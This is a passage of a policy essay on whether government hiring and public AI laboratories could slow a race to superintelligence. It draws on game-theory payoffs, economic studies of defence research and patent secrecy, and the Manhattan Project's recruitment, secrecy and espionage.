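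Even a government that understands the danger of superintelligence may race to build it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it became confident that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

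They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table puts these last two numbers in an unusual order, but their argument requires the order given here.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

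Much depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a country expected 9 instead, it would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that the other would too. If it expected more than 10, it would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman choose a low figure because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Supporters of a national project think such a project could manage those dangers, and the payoff table cannot settle that disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

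In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to sabotage any project close to dominance. They think this threat could deter governments from seeking dominance, and they call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, replied that the scheme needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

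Deterrence through sabotage is difficult partly because sabotage works better on machines than on knowledge. An attacker can disable a data centre, but the researchers will still know how to use the next one their government builds. Deterrence also requires rivals to notice the project in time. Hiring several hundred well-known researchers into government service would be hard to hide, and a foreign government could easily mistake it for the start of a race even if the purpose was to slow one.

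### When AI does more of the research

The labour-market calculation assumes that people are the bottleneck in AI research, but that may not remain true. Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development but has not significantly accelerated the process as a whole. AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44 per cent of all code changes in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

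The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in November, when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's better models and faster releases. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs without people.

The two accounts can both be right. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without making discoveries faster. AI may also contribute a lot to each advance while advances become harder to find, leaving the overall pace much the same. The report's finding is the better guide to the pace of research because it covers the whole process, and people tend to be optimistic in interviews about new products. But the finding describes one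 company in October, and the rise from 44 to 91 per cent took only five months.

Automation could make the policy less effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company's research slows by 0.7 per cent for every 1 per cent of its researchers it loses. Losing 150 of 3,000, as in the first row of the labour-market table, then slows research by 3.5 per cent. If AI takes over enough of the work to reduce the slowdown to 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent lost, losing the same 150 researchers slows research by only 1 per cent.

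Companies that can use AI in place of people will also give up staff more readily when pay rises. If d rose to 2, with s still at 0.5, the government's 300 hires would raise pay by just 4 per cent and take 240 people from the companies. But if each 1 per cent of staff lost slowed research by 0.2 per cent, research would slow by only 1.6 per cent. Officials who judged the policy by headcount would think it was working better than before, although it would be slowing research by less than half as much.

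For now, the opposite may be happening, with each departure doing more damage. While AI systems still need frequent guidance, each researcher can direct a great deal of automated work, so a company that loses one may leave many AI agents and expensive chips with too little direction. Companies know this and will pay almost anything to keep their researchers, so they again lose only 50 people, as in the earlier case. If research slowed by a full 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of staff lost, those departures would slow it by about 1.7 per cent.

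Having AI systems run most experiments would also leave more of the know-how in code and experimental records, and less in researchers' heads. Containment would then depend more on guarding computers relative to controlling where people work. A rival with enough chips might also have its own AI systems rediscover a method without hiring anyone who knows it.

For these reasons, computing power may become a better way to control AI development than employment. Sastry and colleagues recognise that every input to AI development requires skilled people, but they think governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect large data centres and count their chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, whereas algorithms are easy to copy. They also warn that control over computing could concentrate power and that better algorithms may reduce the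 number of chips a developer needs.

The labour-market formula also applies to chips. Their supply responds slowly to demand, so s is close to zero, and almost every chip a public laboratory bought would be one fewer for other buyers. A laboratory with enough computing power to attract good researchers could therefore slow private developers more by buying chips than by hiring, provided it did not use the chips to build another frontier model.

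## Statistical studies of public research and secrecy

The elasticities in the labour-market examples were guesses. Economists have studied the same questions with data from other fields, mostly by looking at what happened when governments spent more on defence research. Some find that the spending makes scientists more expensive for companies. Others find that it leads companies to do more research, which would defeat a policy meant to slow them down.

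### Public spending and scientists' pay

Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) examined how the pay of American scientists and engineers changed with government research spending. It used pay data for 1968 to 1994 from the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of households, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Higher federal spending raised pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP reports that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in all these fields, so the pattern suggests that government spending caused the increases.

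Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so much of any extra money goes to higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee estimates that studies which overlook this may overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent. A programme estimated in this way to have produced 150 extra projects may have produced as few as 100.

Companies with no government contracts have to pay the higher salaries too. When defence projects bid up the pay of electrical engineers, for example, research costs rise for computer manufacturers. Goolsbee concludes that government funding directly crowds out private research. This conclusion is less certain than the finding on pay, because Goolsbee infers the fall in private research from the higher cost. A manufacturer with thin margins might well cut research when engineers become more expensive,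 but a company that believes it is racing for a huge new market may pay the higher salaries and continue its research.

How long pay stays high depends on how quickly newcomers enter the field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, suspected that American students responded weakly to salaries partly because they couldn't find out what the salaries were. A research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, and none supplied figures on the range of pay their graduates earned. Seven of ten business schools sent salary information with the application packet.

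AI salaries have been front-page news, so ignorance of them is unlikely to hold newcomers back in the same way, but other obstacles remain. Noll (2003) argues in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that people rarely change careers for what looks like a temporary boom. By the 1990s, about 50 per cent more American undergraduates wanted to study science and engineering than universities could take. Newcomers to frontier AI need practice on large training runs as well as a university place. A public laboratory with its own large computing centre would give more people that experience, and some of them would later join companies.

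### Contracts that increase private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, find that public research funding leads to more private research. One of their datasets covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and the other covers about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

Governments may favour industries that are already thriving, or rescue ones in decline, so a simple comparison of public and private spending could mislead in either direction. Moretti and colleagues avoid this problem by using defence budgets. American military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of any one industry. Aerospace always depends on this money much more than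 textiles do. For the OECD countries, they multiplied each country's defence research budget by the industry's typical share, taken from American and French records, to predict changes in public funding. They then checked whether private research followed those predicted changes.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in public funding for an industry's research led to an increase of about 5 per cent in its privately funded research the following year. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 9 per cent. For individual French firms the increase was 1.2 per cent, and the equivalent range just includes zero. They published the final version of the paper in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

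The prospect of future equipment orders from a bigger defence budget is probably not the main reason companies do more research, since military wages and purchases unrelated to research did not predict private research spending. Moretti and colleagues suggest three other reasons. Public money may pay for laboratories and training that a firm can reuse in its own projects, help firms that struggle to borrow for risky research, and produce discoveries that other firms in the industry can use.

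In dollars, the effect of public funding rises with the ratio of private to public spending. At the average levels of spending in the OECD data, an extra public dollar brings in about $6 of private research. In American aerospace, where the government already paid for much of the research, $3 billion of defence money in 2002 brought in about $1.9 billion, or 64 cents per dollar. If companies spent 100 times as much as the government, the same percentages would imply $52 of private research for every public dollar. That is hard to believe, so the estimate is not a sound basis for calculating dollar effects in frontier AI.

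In this study, "public research" means research that companies carry out with government money, which leaves out government laboratories and universities. In one version of the analysis, Moretti and colleagues added public spending on research outside business and found that it had no significant effect on companies' own research. That is the closest the study comes to testing public employment, but it is a weak test because it combines universities with government laboratories and doesn't use the defence-budget method to separate cause from coincidence.

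### How both findings can be true

Part of the conflict arises because Goolsbee measured pay, while Moretti and colleagues measured spending, which includes pay. In one of the earlier labour-market examples, government hiring reduced the number of researchers at companies from 3,000 to 2,950 but raised the companies' wage bill by 15 per cent. Measured by spending, private research would have increased, even though the companies employed fewer researchers.

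Moretti and colleagues recognised this problem and also looked at employment. In simple correlations, the number of research staff rose by more than their pay, which suggests the industries did find extra people. The defence-budget method gave the same pattern for French industries, but the results for OECD countries and individual French firms were too imprecise to be useful. Higher pay therefore probably explains only some of the increase in spending.

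The extra people may have come from other industries or from abroad. Suppose an aircraft maker with a defence contract hires electrical engineers from a computer company. Research in the aircraft industry grows, as Moretti and colleagues find, and the computer company has to pay more to keep its engineers, as Goolsbee finds. Losses at the computer company would not lower the estimate of crowding in, and could raise it, because the estimate is partly based on comparing industries that receive a lot of public money with those that receive little.

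The effect on companies also depends on who receives the money. A company paid to do government research ends up with staff, equipment and experience, but it loses staff when the government hires its researchers for a public laboratory. Goolsbee's mechanism therefore fits public hiring better, and the results of Moretti and colleagues fit contracts. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants Congress to fund would probably speed the companies up. Direct hiring could slow them, though it would also make bidding for researchers fiercer.

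A public laboratory could also discourage private research without hiring many people. Noll points out that successful public research can reduce the profit companies expect from competing projects, so they invest less. A government that released a very good model for free might have this effect on AI developers. But Noll thinks the effect is least likely when public research produces knowledge that others can easily copy. If the laboratory also published its methods, companies could build on them.

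Companies abroad could benefit as well. Moretti and colleagues find that when one country's government spent more on research in an industry, private research in that industry rose in other countries. A 10 per cent increase in government spending raised private research abroad by 1.5 to 9 per cent, depending on how they measured closeness between countries. Privately funded research had no such effect across borders and sometimes discouraged foreign competitors. They suggest the difference may arise because publicly funded research is more basic, or because governments require its publication. If publication is the reason, a public laboratory that published freely would help foreign developers more than a secretive one would.

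### What wartime contracts left behind

A temporary programme can stimulate private research long after it closes. During the Second World War, the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid outside contractors for military research. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied its later effects on patenting and industry. A summary of their work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, reports that the programme produced a surge in wartime patents and strengthened local centres of innovation, where discoveries and employment kept growing after the war. The effects lasted through the 1970s, according to ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023).

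One of these centres was Route 128 near Boston, the leading American technology district before Silicon Valley. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* says it would probably not have developed as it did without the wartime money. Officials had good reason to choose contractors in places already strong in research, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth the contracts caused.

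The programme lasted only a few years, but its effects continued for decades. A national AI project that closed once the danger had passed, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects of the one he describes, could likewise leave behind a larger private industry with better-trained staff. But the contractors kept their research teams after the war. If the government employed the researchers itself, it could at least try to keep them.

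### What secrecy orders kept hidden

Secrecy orders on patents show unusually clearly what state secrecy protects and what harm it does. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to seal any application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941, an inventor who broke a secrecy order could face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office sealed more than 11,000 applications, or about one in 25 of those filed during the war. In each field's peak year, it sealed 61 per cent of radar applications and 71 per cent of cryptography applications. At the end of November 1945 the office lifted almost all the orders at once.

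Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, matched wartime archives with nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. The archives list 8,475 of the sealed applications, about three-quarters of the total. Gross left out Manhattan Project patents, which the government kept secret after the war.

Officials sealed the more important inventions, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be unfair. Later patents cited the secret ones over one and a half times as often as others from the same field and year. Gross therefore made use of the fact that most secrecy orders ended on the same day. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for less than a year. The table shows how much longer applicants waited for a patent because of secrecy.

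| Year of application | Extra wait |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years |
| 1941 | 2.3 years |
| 1942 | 1.3 years |
| 1943 | 0.8 years |
| 1944 | 0.4 years |
| 1945 | 0.2 years |

The figures for 1944 and 1945 are too small to distinguish from zero.

To see whether the secrets got out, Gross tracked 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patent applications, such as "radar", which first appeared in a title in March 1942. Nearly 100 of the stems came from secret applications. Until 1945, the secret applications' words appeared in books and other patents no more than other new words did. Their use then jumped and stayed high. Words from applications that officials had examined but not sealed did not become similarly more common in books.

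This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, though general wartime censorship and classification must have helped. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, because a foreign agent's report would not appear in a library. Espionage matters here because governments now worry about foreign agents stealing AI methods.

### What secrecy cost

Secrecy held back inventors who might have built on the sealed work. Among firms outside the wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for differences between fields and years. The gap appears mainly in inventions from three or four years after the original application, then fades. Inventors missed several years in which they could have developed the ideas, though the ideas were not lost permanently. Patents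 did not list citations until 1947, so the records miss some of the earliest follow-on work.

Products based on secret patents also came late. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with almost none of those from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

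Some firms abandoned the affected fields. A firm that had all of its applications in a field sealed was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the five years after the war than a firm that had almost none sealed. Some of the effect lasted until 1960, and small firms reacted most. A few firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but large firms would find that easier, so the stronger reaction among small firms suggests that they did change their research.

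Firms with contracts from the wartime research office showed no detectable loss of citations and no clear retreat from their fields. The government was a ready customer for their work, and they could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers. Gross cannot tell which mattered more. Still, the result is encouraging for a public AI laboratory, since its staff would also have a guaranteed customer and could share secrets with approved colleagues. Secrecy might then hinder mainly outsiders, whose work the policy is meant to slow.

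The overall loss may also have been modest, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. But nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the orders, and Gross warns that secrecy on the same scale could do more damage if it lasted longer.

### Scientists cut off from the frontier

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the resulting damage to science using lists of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

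The share of citations to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to that side's pre-war work did not fall in the same way. Hostility would presumably have reduced citations to the older papers too, so scientists probably hadn't seen the new ones.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, were in the dependent group, while American biologists were not. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Dependent scientists also produced less work that was nominated for a Nobel Prize and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

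Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the less productive half.

Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out the war's many other disruptions to science as explanations. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they allowed for different conditions in each field and on each side. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the dependent scientists had not died in unusual numbers. Their method only compares groups and does not give the total loss to science, since biologists may have suffered from the war as well.

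### From physicists and patents to AI researchers

Goolsbee's finding on pay probably applies to frontier AI, perhaps more strongly. The few thousand people who work on the most capable models are a much smaller group than physicists or aeronautical engineers were, so the same number of government hires would be a larger share of the field. It is harder to predict whether private research would then fall, because AI companies can spend more than almost any computer manufacturer of the 1970s and 1980s could.

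The crowding-in result is a less reliable guide. The largest AI developers have raised money easily, so government contracts would do less to ease financial constraints. Contracts that came with chips or electricity might still speed them up considerably. The estimates also come from established industries in which public funding rose or fell, often by modest amounts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a government enters a small field as a major employer for the first time.

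The patent evidence applies least well to tacit knowledge. A secrecy order covered an invention already written down and could not stop a researcher from taking unwritten know-how to a new employer. The timing also differs, because three or four years of missing follow-on work would cover most of the period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rivals in such a fast-moving field may also rediscover a method long before a secrecy order expires, so the same order could protect less.

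The First World War study matters most for the pace of research, but its implications depend on the kind of public employer. The scientists of 1914 went from open exchange to isolation, whereas AI researchers already work for companies that try to hide their methods from one another. If the best methods stayed inside private companies, researchers who moved to a public laboratory would gradually lose access to frontier knowledge, and the most able would probably lose the most. A single national project, by contrast, could well speed up the work, because it would combine several companies' methods and give its best researchers access to more frontier knowledge than any of them had before.

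## The Manhattan Project and the weapons laboratories

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs by putting many of the world's best physicists to work for one government. It is the closest historical case to a single national AI project. Its scientific centre was Los Alamos, a laboratory on an isolated mesa in New Mexico that opened in spring 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the whole project and told staff to telephone him if anything threatened to delay the bomb by even a day.

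### How Los Alamos found its staff

By 1943 most American physicists already had war work, and many could not leave it. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, reports that Oppenheimer got round this partly by moving whole teams. Groups from Princeton, Stanford, Purdue, Minnesota and Wisconsin brought their own equipment. The Princeton group went to Harvard, took apart a particle accelerator and shipped it to New Mexico. James Conant, who chaired a government committee on defence research, helped get others released from their jobs.

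Los Alamos used two rules to set scientists' pay. It paid younger scientists on the Office of Scientific Research and Development's scale, which depended on their degrees and how long they had held them. It paid others on a principle of "no loss no gain", which kept their monthly rate the same. A professor who had earned $3,000 for a ten-month academic year, for example, would get $3,600 for twelve months.

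These rules caused a lot of resentment. People from industry earned more than academics, and some technicians without degrees earned more than the young scientists above them. Salaries above $400 a month, or about $90,000 a year in today's money, were virtually frozen. By comparison, Anthropic spends nearly $1.3 million a year on its average employee. The laboratory had no system of promotion until February 1944, because officials took months to approve one. David Hawkins and colleagues call salary policy the greatest single difficulty in managing staff. Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, worked in the laboratory's administration and saw these disputes himself.

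Still, most scientists gave up little money by joining. Matching researchers' existing pay would cost far more in AI, about $390 million a year for 300 people at Anthropic's average. A government could afford that, but it would have to defend the salaries in public.

Scientists came because they thought the bomb mattered and found the problem exciting. Senior physicists usually knew people at the laboratory already, and many were eager to join them. These attractions were weaker for technicians and office staff, who were the hardest to find. They endured the same isolation, often without sharing the scientists' interest in the work.

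Groves had planned to put the scientists in uniform. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* describes a compromise under which Oppenheimer could promise recruits a civilian laboratory at first, but they would become officers sometime after the start of 1944. The army later dropped the plan because the civilian arrangement worked.

Some of the workforce had no choice, however. The average scientist or technician was under 30, so most of the men were liable to conscription. From February 1944 the War Department refused to exempt men under 22, even those working on its own projects. The army conscripted young specialists at Los Alamos and then sent them back as soldiers. It also assigned newly trained technical recruits to the laboratory, which had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men at the end of the war. Enlisted men could not resign, and those who were married could not bring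 their wives to live with them. Los Alamos attracted leading physicists, but it could not have doubled in size about every nine months with volunteers alone.

### Open discussion behind a fence

The army normally protected secrets through compartmentalisation. Many of the scientists had experienced this on other war projects and strongly opposed it. They expected problems that nobody could assign to one speciality in advance, so physicists, chemists and engineers would need to talk freely.

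Oppenheimer and the army agreed to allow free discussion inside the laboratory and impose unusually strict controls around it. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security, which assured the scientists that officers would not decide who could talk to whom. A weekly meeting called the Colloquium was open to everyone with a science degree or equivalent training. Regular attendees would have a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, although speakers sometimes left out figures of military value.

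In return, staff gave up much of their personal freedom. For a year and a half they could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside friends, except on laboratory business or in an emergency. The army began censoring mail in December 1943, after rumours of secret censorship led many staff to ask for an official system.

Groves kept restricting the flow of information between Los Alamos and the project's other sites. In the summer of 1943 the laboratory received such vague and contradictory estimates of when it would get uranium and plutonium that its governing board said it could not plan the work and warned of unnecessary delays. The army did not let Oppenheimer visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November.

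Open discussion probably helped most in 1944, when measurements showed that the simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another as in a gun, would not work with plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction early and spoil the explosion. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that August around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and the new design worked a year later. So many specialists probably could not have changed direction that quickly if few of them had known why.

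But Los Alamos was a small part of the project. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Most people on the project built or ran factories, and did so successfully without knowing what the factories were for. People can evidently work fast under compartmentalisation when their tasks are clear. Some frontier AI work is of this kind, such as building data centres, but choosing a training method looks more like the problems at Los Alamos.

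### What the spies took

Army security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies there, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* At least four people at the laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist in the British team, and David Greenglass was an army machinist. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he decided to spy. Historians identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to a Los Alamos article, *Oscar Seborer*.

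Wellerstein thinks Fuchs acted out of political conviction and Hall out of both conviction and youthful ego. Higher salaries would not have stopped either of them, though better vetting might have stopped Fuchs. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the atomic programme, found that American officials had accepted Britain's word for Fuchs without making their own inquiries. Fuchs had been an active Communist as a student in Germany. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in 1938.

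Stricter compartmentalization would have helped less than one might expect. Fuchs needed secret information to do his job. Before moving to Los Alamos, he had worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium needed for a bomb, and he gave that secret to the Soviet Union as well. Groves's limits on sharing information between sites did not help when the same person worked at both. Greenglass was a machinist, not a scientist, but he learned far more than his duties required.

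Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists used as the design for their first bomb. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that the information about plutonium's stray neutrons was also entirely new to Soviet physicists. They had no plutonium to test. Fuchs thus told them both which design would work and which would fail. A researcher who tells a rival AI company about failed training runs gives it similar information.

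Estimates of the time this saved vary:

- The Joint Committee's report put the gain at 18 months or more. But it counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and may not have spied before then, and it left out Hall and Seborer.
- Holloway believed the secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).
- The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years, "according to some estimates", without doing a calculation of its own.
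- Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that intelligence officers, and not Soviet physicists, were responsible for the bomb. Yuli Khariton had led the Soviet weapons laboratory, so this was partly a defence of Khariton's own work.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate a good figure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Producing the uranium or plutonium was also most of the work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, first promised a bomb for 1947, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. It was desperately short of uranium in 1945, and problems with its first plutonium-producing reactor delayed it by a year. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov believed one find of about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year on their first experimental reactor.

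It therefore seems plausible that the stolen American design saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it could save time only if the plutonium was ready. If Soviet physicists would have finished their own design while waiting for plutonium, the theft saved them much less than that. By contrast, an AI company that already has enough chips could use a stolen training method immediately.

Discovering the leak also sped up the race. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Four days after his written confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the Fuchs case definitely influenced the order that followed. Soviet physicists had recommended building a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who oversaw their work, did not act on the recommendation until Truman's announcement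 appeared in the newspapers. Stalin then approved the project within the month.

Secrecy could itself reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, and found that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that they must be working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, as the Linda Hall Library recounts. Stalin approved a small research project that September. Holloway traces the decision to intelligence reports, so the letter may have had little effect, but Flerov was right about the Americans and the British. If AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing now, it would reveal less, because companies already keep so much of their work secret.

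### The exodus after 1945

When the war ended, the laboratory's staff lost their strongest reason to stay. Truslow and Smith (1961) write in *Manhattan District History* that technical work almost stopped. Physicists had become famous, and universities wanted to rebuild their departments. Universities and some companies offered salary increases large enough to tempt people to compare offers. Graduate students had degrees to finish, and the enlisted men mostly wanted to go home. A severe water shortage that winter drove more people away.

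Oppenheimer gave up the directorship in October 1945. The eight leaders of the laboratory's seven technical divisions, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, all left between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946.

Norris Bradbury, the new director, planned for a staff about a third of its wartime size. In February 1946 the laboratory adopted a better pay scale and announced that from 1 September it would stop paying for most people's journeys home, which forced the undecided to choose whether to stay. The laboratory survived, largely because nearly every new division leader had already worked there for some time. Many former staff also came back as consultants. Los Alamos kept a good deal of its tacit knowledge, although the people who had left also had that knowledge.

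Some of that knowledge soon helped Britain build its own bomb. Most of the British scientists had gone home by the end of 1946. One of them, William Penney, led the team that tested Britain's first bomb in October 1952, even though the United States had by then stopped sharing nuclear secrets. Penney had done nothing wrong, and knowledge would leave a multinational AI laboratory in the same way whenever a member government withdrew and called its researchers home.

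### Restricted Data and the contractors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the United States control what scientists did with their knowledge after they left the weapons programme. The Act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the programme from January 1947. It also created Restricted Data, a category of information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of their materials. This information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. A former Los Alamos physicist who worked out a new bomb design at a university could not legally publish it. The most serious offences, committed with intent to harm the country, could carry the death penalty.

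The Act also required the FBI to investigate people before they saw Restricted Data, a requirement that is the origin of today's nuclear clearances. Until then the bureau had no authority to investigate atomic workers with access to secrets, according to *Crime of the Century* (2022), a reprint of a Reader's Digest article on the atomic spies. Fuchs had passed on secrets for years before the new rules existed.

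The secrecy law on Restricted Data bound former employees more firmly than a company's confidentiality agreement could. Another rule gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb material, so a scientist who ignored the secrecy law still had nothing to build with and no company to join. Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954, but weapons remained a government monopoly.

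The government did not employ most of the scientists directly. The University of California had run Los Alamos under contract since 1943, and its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, intended the university to leave secret weapons research when the war ended. Instead, the arrangement became "a more or less permanent marriage" (Pelfrey, 2018). The Atomic Energy Commission set up its other national laboratories similarly. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the Commission expected the universities to provide leadership and an academic atmosphere as well as staff.

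A contractor could be a more familiar employer, but it did not necessarily control pay. During the war, an army officer in Los Angeles could veto pay rises for university employees in New Mexico, whose work the officer knew only in outline. The worst of the dispute over salaries ended in July 1944, when the laboratory's new personnel director won some independence in setting them. A contractor-run AI laboratory would need that independence from the start.

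### A rival inside the government

The government's own laboratories raced each other despite its monopoly. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was not pursuing the hydrogen bomb hard enough, and left in 1951 to campaign for a second weapons laboratory. Bradbury and the Commission's main scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea. They feared it would divide a small pool of experts. But the air force supported Teller, as did Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The Commission gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

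Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device only two months later, so the charge that it was slow looks unfair. Livermore's first two test devices failed in 1953, but the laboratory later designed the small warhead for the navy's Polaris missile. Its supporters say the competition produced better weapons and gave the government a second opinion on difficult designs.

The two laboratories had the same customer and employer. A later contract, published by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows the University of California running both. They had little opportunity to bid up each other's salaries, so they competed for projects, test explosions and prestige. Public employment had ended the bidding for staff but not the competition to build new weapons. Forethought's warning that teams inside a single AI project might still race each other therefore has a good precedent.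 A government that wanted a slower race would have to refuse people like Teller, who may have powerful allies and a reasonable case for a second team.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Many of its charges concerned old Communist associations, which Groves had known about when he ordered the original clearance in 1943. But the Commission also treated Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a security concern, alleging that he had persuaded other leading scientists not to work on the weapon and had slowed its development.

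In the spring of 1954, a three-member board heard almost four weeks of evidence on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Groves testified that the stricter law of 1946 would not permit the clearance the army had given Oppenheimer in wartime. Teller said the country's vital interests would be safer in other hands. The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one. In 2022 the US energy secretary found that the Commission had broken its own rules and cancelled its decision.

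The hearing badly damaged morale. Hundreds of Los Alamos scientists signed a protest, and many physicists stopped speaking to Teller. The hearing's effect on recruitment is much less certain. Both weapons laboratories had plenty of money and equipment to offer, and they continued to grow in the 1950s. The hearing probably discouraged senior academics most, since they were free to turn down government advisory work and had more to lose from a public inquiry. Younger researchers tend to follow their example.

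Researchers may join a public laboratory to influence what gets built, but after 1954 scientists knew that they could lose their clearance, and with it their access to the work, for using that influence. A public AI laboratory would need to protect staff who argued against a project, especially if the government hoped they would sometimes slow the work down.

### What is different about AI

Los Alamos did well at attracting researchers and very well on pace, but poorly on containment. Four conditions helped it, and AI currently has none of them.

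The first was the absence of a private industry. In 1943 no company sold atomic bombs or paid physicists in shares, so the government competed for them with universities and other war projects. An AI project would have to hire researchers from some of the best-funded companies in the world. It would also have to decide what happened to the shares they held, a problem that did not arise under "no loss no gain".

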